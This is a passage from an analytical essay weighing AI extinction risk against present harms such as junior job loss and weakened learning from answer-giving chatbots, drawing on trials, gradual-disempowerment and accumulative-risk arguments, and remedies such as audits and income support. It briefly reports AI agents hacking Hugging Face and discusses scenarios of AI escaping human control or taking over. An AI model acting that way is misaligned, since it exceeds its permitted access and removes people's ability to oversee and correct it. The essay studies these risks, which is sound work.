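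The trial is better evidence that AI caused harm than any of the studies of jobs, because it assigned the tools at random. It does not show how much AI has damaged education as a whole. The sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in one subject and used an older model, GPT-4. Pupils may also behave differently at home, where they choose when to ask for an answer and nobody takes the chatbot away before the next assignment.

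AI can also help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which those given hints and worked solutions from ChatGPT improved by 17% in mathematics, compared with 1.85% for those given no help. The gains from ChatGPT's help were not statistically distinguishable from the gains from help written by human tutors. These results are compatible with the Turkish trial, because someone who copies a worked solution may learn nothing from it, even if studying it would have taught them.

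More recent research also suggests that how people use AI matters more than which model they use. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of mentoring for disadvantaged students, concluded that AI can help students manage their own learning when it is not allowed to give answers and must ask about strategy. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review that combined the results of earlier studies, found no significant difference in effect between platforms or versions of ChatGPT. If better models do not by themselves improve learning, schools cannot expect the problem to disappear as AI improves.

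There is less evidence for younger children. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* (2026) mentions one study in which a specially designed chatbot improved primary pupils' performance on word problems, and calls it promising but not enough to generalise from. Young children may also be less able to notice when a chatbot is wrong.

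If priority depends on certainty, damage to education has a better claim to it than job loss, at least where pupils have unrestricted access to AI. But the research establishes harm from one way of using AI and benefits from others, so it supports rules about how schools use chatbots more than it supports treating AI in schools as a disaster.

### Delay and repair

People who put present harms first can reasonably argue that each year of inaction adds another group of people whom later policies will not help. Delay matters most when help is only useful before a certain time. A pupil who takes her final exams in June gains nothing from a rule her school introduces in September, and a graduate who spends three years outside his profession may find that employers prefer someone who has just left university.

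Such losses can last, but many shrink. In one study that Lambert and Schindler cite, Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) followed Canadian men who graduated in recessions. The men earned about 9% less at first, but half of that gap had closed after five years, and it had gone after about ten. If the gap closed steadily, the total loss was a little under half a year's pay. That is serious for a young person, but the government could compensate them later.

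A career that AI interrupts might not recover in this way. Demand for accountants returns after a recession, but it may not return if software does the accounts. Missed learning can also do harm years later. Conversable Economist's *the job market for recent college graduates* (2026) lists schooling lost in the pandemic as one possible reason employers are hiring fewer recent graduates. If that is right, pupils who let a chatbot do their work now may struggle to find jobs in the 2030s.

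Extinction cannot be undone, but that alone does not make it more urgent. How much a year's delay matters depends on what people could have done in that year that they cannot do later. If systems able to kill everyone were 50 years away, delaying safety work by a year might matter very little. If the danger could arrive within a few years, or if safety research takes decades, that delay could do more harm than a year's delay in dealing with any other AI harm.

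Political change can also make the effects of delay hard to reverse. Hindustan Times' *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* argues that governments should act on job loss before the owners of AI become too powerful to tax. On this view, waiting prolongs workers' hardship and also reduces the government's ability to help them. This is a better reason for urgency than the losses of this year's graduates, but it depends on a prediction about how rich and powerful those owners will become, so it loses the advantage of relying only on harms people can already see.

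### Tested remedies

The Turkish trial tested a remedy as well as a harm. A ministry could give a tutor that withholds answers to a random half of its schools first and compare exam results a year later. If the tutor failed, the ministry could stop paying for it. Nobody can run an equivalent trial of a policy against extinction, because every country shares the outcome and the trial could not be repeated.

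For workers, the same Hindustan Times article recommends wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when someone has to take a worse-paid job. It can help people find better work and may eventually pay for itself. The article also cites Denmark, where the state helps people train for new occupations and has shortened their time out of work.

These are tested remedies for ordinary job loss, where the worker can move to another occupation. The article acknowledges that in an economy where AI did all the work, people "will need help surviving, not adjusting". It also notes that help for workers did not prevent a political backlash after perhaps two million Americans lost their jobs to Chinese imports between 1999 and 2011. Governments therefore have the least experience of what would help if AI did all the work, which is the forecast that makes job loss look comparable to extinction.

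The right remedy also depends on the cause. If remote work explains most of the fall in junior hiring, Lambert and Schindler think better management could solve much of the problem, for example by finding new ways to supervise beginners. They think more drastic policies would be needed if AI were the main cause. A government that taxed AI to bring back jobs lost to remote work could spend a great deal and help few graduates.

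Schools face a different difficulty, which is that pupils may not choose the better tool, even though the trial shows that one exists. A tutor that refuses to give answers protects pupils only while they use it, and most of them can open an ordinary chatbot on their phones. Supervised exams would not make pupils learn the material, though they would at least reveal what pupils had failed to learn.

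People who put extinction first can object that preferring tested remedies favours problems that are easy to study, even when an untested programme has a larger expected benefit. People who put present harms first can reply that nobody can know whether money spent on an untestable programme has done any good, so mistakes can continue for years. This is a strong reason to choose the tested programme when the expected benefits are similar, but a much weaker one when the untested programme's expected benefit is a hundred times larger and that estimate is more than a guess.

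### Identified and statistical victims

A journalist can name and interview a translator who has lost her clients to a chatbot. A safety programme that might prevent extinction gives each of 8.2 billion people a very slightly better chance of survival, so for now nobody can identify a particular person it would save. In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), the economist Thomas Schelling described how this difference affects people's responses. He wrote that people would send money for a six-year-old girl who needed an operation, but few would shed a tear over a tax decision that led to slightly more deaths in hospitals.

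Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) tested whether people give more to help one identified person than to help many people described by statistics. Participants could give away some of the $5 they had earned for taking part. Those who read about a hungry seven-year-old called Rokia gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Maier, Wong and Feldman later repeated the experiment with a larger sample and did not find the effect. The effect may therefore be weaker than many psychologists believed, and it would be rash to explain concern about present harms as a bias of this kind.

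Even where people favour identified victims, they may have a good reason. Suppose a mining company can pay either to rescue one trapped miner or to install equipment that will probably save two miners over the next ten years. Many people think the company must rescue the trapped miner. Someone who counts only lives would call that a mistake, because the two later deaths would be just as real, even though no one can yet say who would die.

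A defender of the rescue can answer that the trapped miner will almost certainly die without help, while each of his colleagues faces only a small risk. If fairness means giving priority to the person with the most to lose, he comes first. But this argument depends on how concentrated the danger is, so it would apply equally if rescuers knew that one miner was trapped but not which one.

A worker's lost income can matter more when the loss is larger, at least on the view that people's claims depend on their prospects, and a government can legitimately consider that. Knowing who she is does not make her loss more important. A government that helps a translator only because she appeared on television, while ignoring a cleaner in the same position, treats people unfairly.

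Many victims of present harms are also statistical. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that the gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more, so nobody can identify the graduates who would otherwise have been hired. In the Turkish trial, pupils with the unrestricted chatbot did worse on average, but no individual pupil could prove that she would have done better without it. It is therefore too simple to contrast real people harmed now with imaginary people harmed later, and extinction would also kill people who are already alive.

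### Who is answerable

Part of the case from justice is that a company that harms somebody by selling a defective product owes her compensation, even if the money could do more good elsewhere. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, made a related point about the law in September 2026. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, quotes her as saying that officials can already charge companies and their chief executives over "dangerous, unvetted, or defective products". She wanted them to enforce those laws alongside any new ones.

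This reason is strongest for harms such as fraud, discrimination and unsafe products, and weaker for job loss. A firm that buys software instead of hiring a trainee has usually broken no promise to the trainee, who may never have applied, and its customers may benefit from lower prices. The trainee can still have a claim to a fair share of the gains from new technology, but that claim is on the government, which decides how those gains are shared, and is not a claim to damages for a wrong.

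Responsibility for lost learning is also divided. A company designs a chatbot that readily gives answers, a school sets homework that the chatbot can do, and a pupil decides to copy. The trial by Bastani and colleagues strengthens the case against companies and schools because it shows a safer design was possible.

Extinction also raises a question of justice. When Coxon accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, he was objecting to their imposing a risk on people who had not agreed to it. Anyone who thinks a company wrongs its customers by selling a dangerous product should also think it wrong to endanger everybody, if the danger is real. But courts usually act after an injury, when they can identify the victim and the cause. That would be too late for extinction, so holding companies accountable for the risk would require inspections, licences or penalties before anyone died.

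Justice can therefore justify guaranteeing present victims a minimum, whatever else the government does. A worker who has been unlawfully dismissed should not have to prove that her case matters more than safety research. It is harder to argue from justice that all present harms should receive more effort than all future risks, because not every present harm wrongs someone, and some risks of future harm already wrong people today.

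### Ranking risks by the strength of the evidence

El Louadi (2025), who teaches at a management institute in Tunis, used several of these reasons to rank AI risks in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He put labour displacement, bias and the concentration of power in a first level of "observable" risks, and misaligned superintelligence and AI that repeatedly improves itself in a second level of "speculative" ones. He wants governments to concentrate on the first level and treat near-term catastrophe as unlikely until there is concrete, reproducible evidence to the contrary.

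Anybody can check the ranking, and it limits the influence of frightening stories. But El Louadi does not apply it consistently. He gives more than 300 million jobs "at risk" as the current impact of labour displacement, but that is an estimate of jobs that might be lost. He also leaves out damage to education, for which there is better evidence that AI is the cause.

He also treats tractability unevenly. He says that people can do almost nothing about misaligned superintelligence, but he calls the alignment problems of existing models highly tractable and says that standard techniques have reduced serious failures. If those techniques will also work on more powerful systems, he is too pessimistic about preventing catastrophe, and if they will not, their success with today's models offers little reassurance about future ones.

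El Louadi argues that decades without a runaway increase in machine intelligence should make people more sceptical. How much more depends on how likely the danger, if real, was to have shown itself by now. Suppose somebody starts with a 10% belief that AI will eventually escape human control with disastrous results, and assumes that clear warning signs would appear only if the danger were real. If she thinks a real danger had a 90% chance of producing such signs by 2025, their absence should reduce her belief to about 1%. If she thinks the chance was only 20%, her belief should fall only to about 8%. People who fear extinction mostly expect the danger to come from systems more capable than any that existed in 2025, so for them the absence of signs by then is weak evidence against it.

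The main objection to El Louadi's rule is that conclusive evidence of extinction would come too late to be useful, though warning signs might come in time. He wrote eight months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and a ranking based on evidence should change when people observe a loss of control like that. He accepts that the data up to 2025 do not rule out faster progress later.

Some of the people who want action on present harms reject the rule too. The Hindustan Times article says there is no evidence yet of AI destroying many jobs, but that a government that waits for conclusive evidence before building a safety net will be too late. Lazar and his co-authors supported the precautionary principle, which holds that people should sometimes act against a serious danger before they can prove it. They wanted institutions that would reduce existing risks and prepare society for new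 ones. Anyone who accepts early action against mass unemployment but opposes it against extinction needs a reason other than lack of proof, such as a much lower probability or the absence of any promising policy.

The strength of the evidence may be a better guide to how to respond to each harm than to which harm should come first. A school system has enough evidence to restrict chatbots that give students answers. A labour ministry has enough to track hiring by age and occupation and to prepare wage insurance, but not enough to attribute every job loss to AI. For extinction, where the evidence is weakest and a mistake would be permanent, a government could start by funding independent tests of powerful models and giving officials the power to halt a dangerous one. This would cost less than acting as though catastrophe were certain, but it would protect people only if the tests revealed the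 danger while officials could still control the system.

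## Whether the harms share causes and remedies

People who put extinction first and people who put present harms first usually treat the harms as separate. If the harms are connected, ranking them may be a mistake, because work on one could also reduce another. Whether it does depends on how they are connected. If a storm floods a town and also brings down its power line, a flood wall would prevent the flood but not the power cut. If the floodwater itself cuts the power by reaching a substation, the wall would prevent both. Extinction and job loss could likewise share a cause, or one could lead to the other.

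### Unemployment and extinction as one problem

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, thinks people should not treat mass unemployment and extinction as distinct issues. In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (Grace, 2026), she starts from a short argument that AI could cause human extinction. In this argument, companies will build AI that does everything better than humans, turn it into agents that act independently, and fail to give those agents the right aims. People will then struggle to get what they want, because more capable agents with different aims will compete with them for resources and influence.

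People normally get their way by earning a salary, investing, making allies, persuading others and taking part in politics, and Grace argues that AI could outdo them at each. She considers an AI that deliberately kills everyone an unusual example of this. If people lost only their salaries, she thinks the upheaval would be terrible but would probably not lead to extinction. However, she finds it implausible that people who could no longer compete for any job would still do well at political strategy and persuasion. She compares asking whether someone fears job loss or extinction more to asking whether he wears a seat belt to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying.

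Grace allows two exceptions. Unemployment could happen without extinction if companies built AI that cared about people in the right way, and extinction could happen without unemployment if a very capable AI decided to kill everyone. These exceptions are broad, because alignment researchers are trying to build AI that cares about people, and neither a sudden takeover nor an attack with an AI-designed virus requires unemployment.

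Her argument also applies only to AI that does everything better than people. Economists have so far found much smaller job losses, mainly among young people in a few occupations, and these do not require such a system.

If Grace is right, capable AI with the wrong aims is a common cause of unemployment and extinction. A government could give every displaced worker an income without changing those aims. Her argument is therefore a reason to work on alignment or slow AI down, but it gives no reason to expect retraining to prevent extinction.

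### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that job loss could itself lead to catastrophe, even if no AI ever tried to seize power. In outline, their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work.
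2. AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for that work, and organisations that insist on using people lose out to those that do not.
3. Less money reaches people as wages, so businesses have less reason to make what people want.
4. Governments that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to answer to their citizens.
5. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse, because companies that gain from replacing people can spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion.
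6. People can no longer command resources or influence decisions, and may eventually be unable to feed themselves.

The economy now depends heavily on people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and that about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Governments also need people to staff their armies and police forces, and those people can refuse orders. If AI did this work too, a government could ignore protests more safely.

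The best evidence for the fourth step comes from "rentier states", which get their income from sources such as oil instead of taxing their citizens, and tend to be less accountable to them. Norway is an exception, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs its people to work, and no country has yet governed people whose work it did not need. Pensioners keep their political influence after they stop working, but they are also an imperfect comparison because they live among people who still work and pay taxes.

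Even if every step happened, the result might not be extinction. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people are comfortable but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot meet their basic needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost every realistic way to regain their influence. It is therefore easier to argue that gradual disempowerment is an existential risk than that it is an extinction risk.

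Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely this is. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put the chance that humanity gradually gives up control to AI and dies out as a result at 50%, with most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. This is a personal judgement, like the other estimates of extinction. The overall chance depends heavily on how likely each step is. Suppose catastrophe requires four things to happen: AI replaces most human work, people lose their economic influence, governments stop answering to them, and they cannot reverse the change. The chance of all four is 6% if each has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, and 41% if each has an 80% chance. Claiming that the losses reinforce one another amounts to claiming that the later probabilities are high.

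In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks they are lower. He objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, and show societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In practice, people who expect a technology to harm them organise against it, which can slow or reverse a trend. New York's law against using AI to displace government workers is a small example. But Jedlička thinks conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI could itself cause great disruption, so he does not conclude that people are safe.

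His criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not notice the danger and stop it. They answer that those who resist the pressure to use AI will lose out to those who give in. This is more convincing for countries than for companies, because a government can forbid all firms in its territory to replace certain workers, so that none gains an advantage over domestic competitors by doing so, but no authority can impose the same rule on rival governments. Job loss therefore seems least likely to lead to disempowerment where a government still responds to its people and does not fear falling behind other countries.

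### AI safety and the future of work

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) uses the argument about disempowerment to criticise the field of AI safety. It argues that researchers concentrate on harmful content, manipulation and catastrophic misuse, and neglect what may be the greatest immediate risk, that AI will take away people's agency and economic dignity at work. It recommends support for displaced workers, payment for people whose work companies use to train AI, and the involvement of a wider range of people in AI policy.

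Most of the risks that Hazra and colleagues list would matter even if nobody ever lost control of AI. These include growing inequality between workers, poorer countries' dependence on foreign AI, and students who learn less because a chatbot does the hard part. Hazra and colleagues cite Kulveit and colleagues for the idea that replacing workers weakens human control, but they do not try to show that this is likely. Their paper therefore makes a stronger case for caring about harms to work than for treating those harms as a route to catastrophe. They also still rank harms, since they want AI safety to put one ahead of others, as the title makes clear.

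### Damage that accumulates

Job loss could also contribute to catastrophe by making society more fragile. Toby Ord calls something a "risk factor" if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to without being one itself. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it might not end civilisation but could lead governments to build or use weapons that would. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argued that AI that already existed could also be a risk factor, for instance by encouraging an arms race between states.

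*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) developed this into a distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative one builds from smaller harms that weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which no single emission does much harm.

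She illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. Fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments, too distrusted and divided to cooperate, drift into war.

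Job loss is only one of several weaknesses in this scenario, and it does not cause the blackout. Better support for workers might keep a society calmer during the blackout, but it would not protect the power stations. It is therefore hard to say how much of the risk a jobs programme would remove, though removing even a small part could be valuable. Suppose there were a 1% chance of a collapse that killed everyone, and preventing mass unemployment reduced that chance by a tenth, although nobody has good evidence for either number. The chance of extinction would then fall by 0.1 percentage points, ten times as much as under the extinction programme in the earlier worked example.

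To the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how a crisis can spread, but not that people would be unable to recover from one, and they did recover from that disruption. She sees no inherent reason to think accumulative catastrophe less plausible than the decisive kind, which is a reason to study it but doesn't establish how likely it is.

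### Whether weaker learning could lead to loss of control

Damage to education could make a catastrophe more likely if it left too few people able to tell when an AI system was wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this problem, the "irony of automation", in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are less prepared when they need to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this to AI agents and warns that some users may never learn the skills they would need to intervene.

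The loss of beginners' jobs could have the same effect. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), people's ability to check AI's work depends on experience that they used to gain through apprenticeship. Companies might use a second AI to check the first, but if it misses the same mistakes, it will give false confidence. Mollick's trainee cannot judge what the chatbot has produced, which is therefore a problem for safety as well as for her career.

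People can also give up control while keeping their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If people in those teams defer to the AI and the teams still do better than unaided workers, important work could drift away from what people value without anyone losing their job, so the change would not show up in employment figures.

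The evidence supports the beginning of this chain much better than the end. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) presents its results as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment, but finding that people give up sooner on problems does not show that they have lost influence over the economy or the state. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cautions that studies comparing heavy and light users at one time do not establish a decline in skill. People who already found critical thinking hard may use AI more. The Turkish trial avoids this problem, but only for one school subject.

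The effect of worse education on extinction risk also depends on whose judgement declines. A small group of specialists tests the most powerful models, and a country could still train enough of them if the average pupil learned less. A general decline would do more harm through elections, since voters who could not assess claims about AI would be worse at choosing who controls it. This route to extinction is plausible, but it is longer and less certain than the one Kulveit and colleagues trace from job loss. AI might also help to solve the problem. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes simulated practice as a way to rebuild expertise when apprenticeships disappear.

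Mass job loss could damage education. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments paid for mass schooling partly because they needed capable workers and soldiers. If governments expected AI to do that work, they might spend less on schools, and students might see less reason to study. The researchers call this "anticipatory disinvestment" because it could begin before the jobs disappeared. A government that wanted to protect education might then also have to protect the demand for educated people.

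### What the remedies would do

Even if the harms had no common cause, the same remedies might reduce several of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and takes extinction seriously, argues that everyday harms and existential risk rarely require opposite policies, because most measures that help with one are helpful or neutral for the other. He makes exceptions for the division of limited resources and for short-term fixes that work on today's AI but would fail on more powerful systems. He also accepts that political attention can be limited.

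"Helpful or neutral" covers two different cases. A measure against one harm is helpful for another if it makes efforts against the other more effective or more likely, which makes the two efforts complements. A neutral measure doesn't conflict with efforts against the other harm, but both still need funding. The table gives a judgement of what six commonly proposed remedies would do.

| Remedy | Extinction risk | Jobs | Education | Evidence or reasoning |
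|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing frontier development | Probably helps | Helps a little | Little effect | Experts' forecasts for extinction risk; otherwise reasoning, since firms and pupils would keep existing models |
| Independent audits | Helps if auditors find the danger and can stop a release | Almost untouched | Helps only if auditors test for it | Reasoning |
| Developer liability | Helps a little | Almost untouched | Could help | Reasoning: companies avoid harms for which people can sue them |
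| Limits on open release of powerful models | Helps against misuse, but may concentrate power | Unclear | May harm slightly | Reasoning |
| Income support or taxes on capital | Unclear | Helps workers, but may not save jobs | Little direct effect | Experience of ordinary job loss, not of mass unemployment |
| Rules for chatbots in schools | Almost untouched | Little effect | Helps if pupils follow them | Randomised trial of a tutor that gave hints |

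Slowing frontier development comes closest to helping with all the harms, because it acts on a cause they share. Workers and governments would have longer to adapt, but a pause would not stop firms from replacing people with the models they already had. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought catastrophe was less likely if AI progressed slowly. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that a country that slowed down alone might lose influence to countries where people had even less control over AI.

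Slower development could also delay useful tutoring. The delay would probably do little harm at present, because how pupils use AI seems to matter more than which model they use. Schools could gain more by designing better tutors around existing models than by waiting for stronger ones. Delay could do much more harm in other fields. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions medical breakthroughs as one of AI's potential benefits, and a delay would harm patients who needed them.

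The effect of an audit depends on what auditors look for. A test of whether a model can help to make a virus doesn't show whether it writes pupils' essays for them. The same inspectors could in principle check both, but few measures would let them check whether a model puts people out of work, since that depends on how employers use it.

Liability has a similar limit, because replacing a worker with software is usually legal. It could discourage a company from selling a homework tool it knew was harmful, if courts accepted lost learning as an injury. It could help prevent extinction only by making companies pay for smaller accidents that happened first.

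Some forms of liability might even speed up disempowerment. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", a kind of company with human owners, to handle liability for AI agents. It considers the objection that A-corps would help AI take over more of the economy, and replies that protection against this has to be political. For example, voters could keep AI out of critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only if it had a record of trustworthy behaviour. This would work only if voters still had enough influence to impose such rules.

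### Where the remedies conflict

When a company releases a powerful model openly, anyone can download, run and alter it, and the company cannot take it back. Limits on open release make it harder for a terrorist to obtain a dangerous model, but they also leave the technology with fewer companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that the owners of AI could turn concentrated economic power into political power while everyone else's interests count for less. Limits on open release could therefore reduce the risk of misuse but increase the risk of gradual disempowerment. They could also deprive schools of free models for building their own tutors.

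Hazra and colleagues object to the closed approach of the leading AI companies and want them to open their training data, so that artists and writers can be paid. A company could disclose its training data without letting anyone download the model, so this demand conflicts less with safety than it seems to. Safety limits could also apply only above a certain level of capability, which would leave smaller models available to schools. These compromises would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because a few companies would still control the most powerful systems.

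Mowshowitz thinks conflicts of this kind are more serious between catastrophic risks than between catastrophe and everyday harms. Someone who mainly fears a tyrant or a monopoly will want many people to control AI, which makes it harder to stop anyone from building a system that escapes human control, while someone who mainly fears such a system may accept an authority powerful enough to become a tyranny. Kasirzadeh suggests combining central oversight of the most advanced development with many separate bodies that monitor accumulating harm in particular sectors. That would help only if those bodies could also hold the central authority to account.

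*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* argues that if AI causes mass unemployment, governments will need measures such as a wealth tax and a universal basic income to limit inequality and keep up demand for what AI produces. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a route to catastrophe in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to afford to survive. Income support would also interrupt that route at its last step.

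But such payments could leave people poorly protected against their own government. Kulveit and colleagues, who list taxes on AI revenue among their possible remedies, warn that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens who used to pay for the government would depend on it for their income, and the government would need their cooperation less. A government that paid everyone out of AI profits would also have a financial reason not to slow AI down.

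Giving people shares in AI companies instead of a state income might preserve more of their independence. Kulveit and colleagues also cite a doubt about this from the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the wealth. Unemployed people would still need money, but these doubts are a reason to combine income support with protections for voting, protest and courts, which a finance ministry might not consider part of the same policy.

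### Agreement without a shared theory

People who disagree about which harm matters most can still support the same law. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that they do this through an "incompletely theorised agreement", an idea from constitutional law. The parties agree on a measure and set aside their disagreement about why it is right. This suits cases where action is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of what such agreements have made possible.

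A union and a safety group might both support outside audits without having to persuade each other, the union because it wants to know how employers' software treats workers and the safety group because it fears loss of control. Stix and Maas think that policymakers pay more attention to a united group of experts than to rival ones. They cite the scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s, whose agreement on concrete goals helped prepare the way for a 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. They contrast this with a public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers in 2003, which left a caricature of their field. A few chosen cases cannot establish a rule, but Narayanan similarly thinks that the two AI coalitions have benefited from each other's work. Price thinks a joined-up approach also reduces the risk of inefficient specialisation.

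Stix and Maas suggest four policy areas: norms for publishing risky research, military AI, protecting public debate from disinformation, and protecting people from surveillance and manipulation. None is about unemployment or schools. Agreement may be easier in these four areas because the same system can be harmful now and more dangerous later. A tool that manipulates voters today could help a future AI manipulate everyone, but there is no equally direct connection between a chatbot that does homework and one that escapes human control.

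Stix and Maas acknowledge several weaknesses. An agreement may break down when AI changes, because the parties never worked out how far it extended. It may also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. And the parties may agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible" development, when they need something definite, such as a certificate that requires particular safety tests.

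Even a specific measure may be weak, because each side can refuse whatever it dislikes. Suppose a safety group wants officials to be able to halt a dangerous model, and a union wants employers to negotiate before they replace staff with AI. If each thinks the other's demand will lose them votes, they may settle for a requirement to publish reports. Both could call this a success, although it would not stop a dangerous model or save any jobs. They might do better if each supported the other's stronger demand, but they would need to trust each other to keep the bargain.

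The disagreement also returns when somebody has to divide resources. A union and a safety group could together persuade a government to create an audit office with 20 staff. The office would then have to decide how many of them should test new models for dangerous capabilities and how many should examine hiring software or school chatbots. The two sides could not use their agreement to settle this, because they had reached it by setting aside the reasons they would need.
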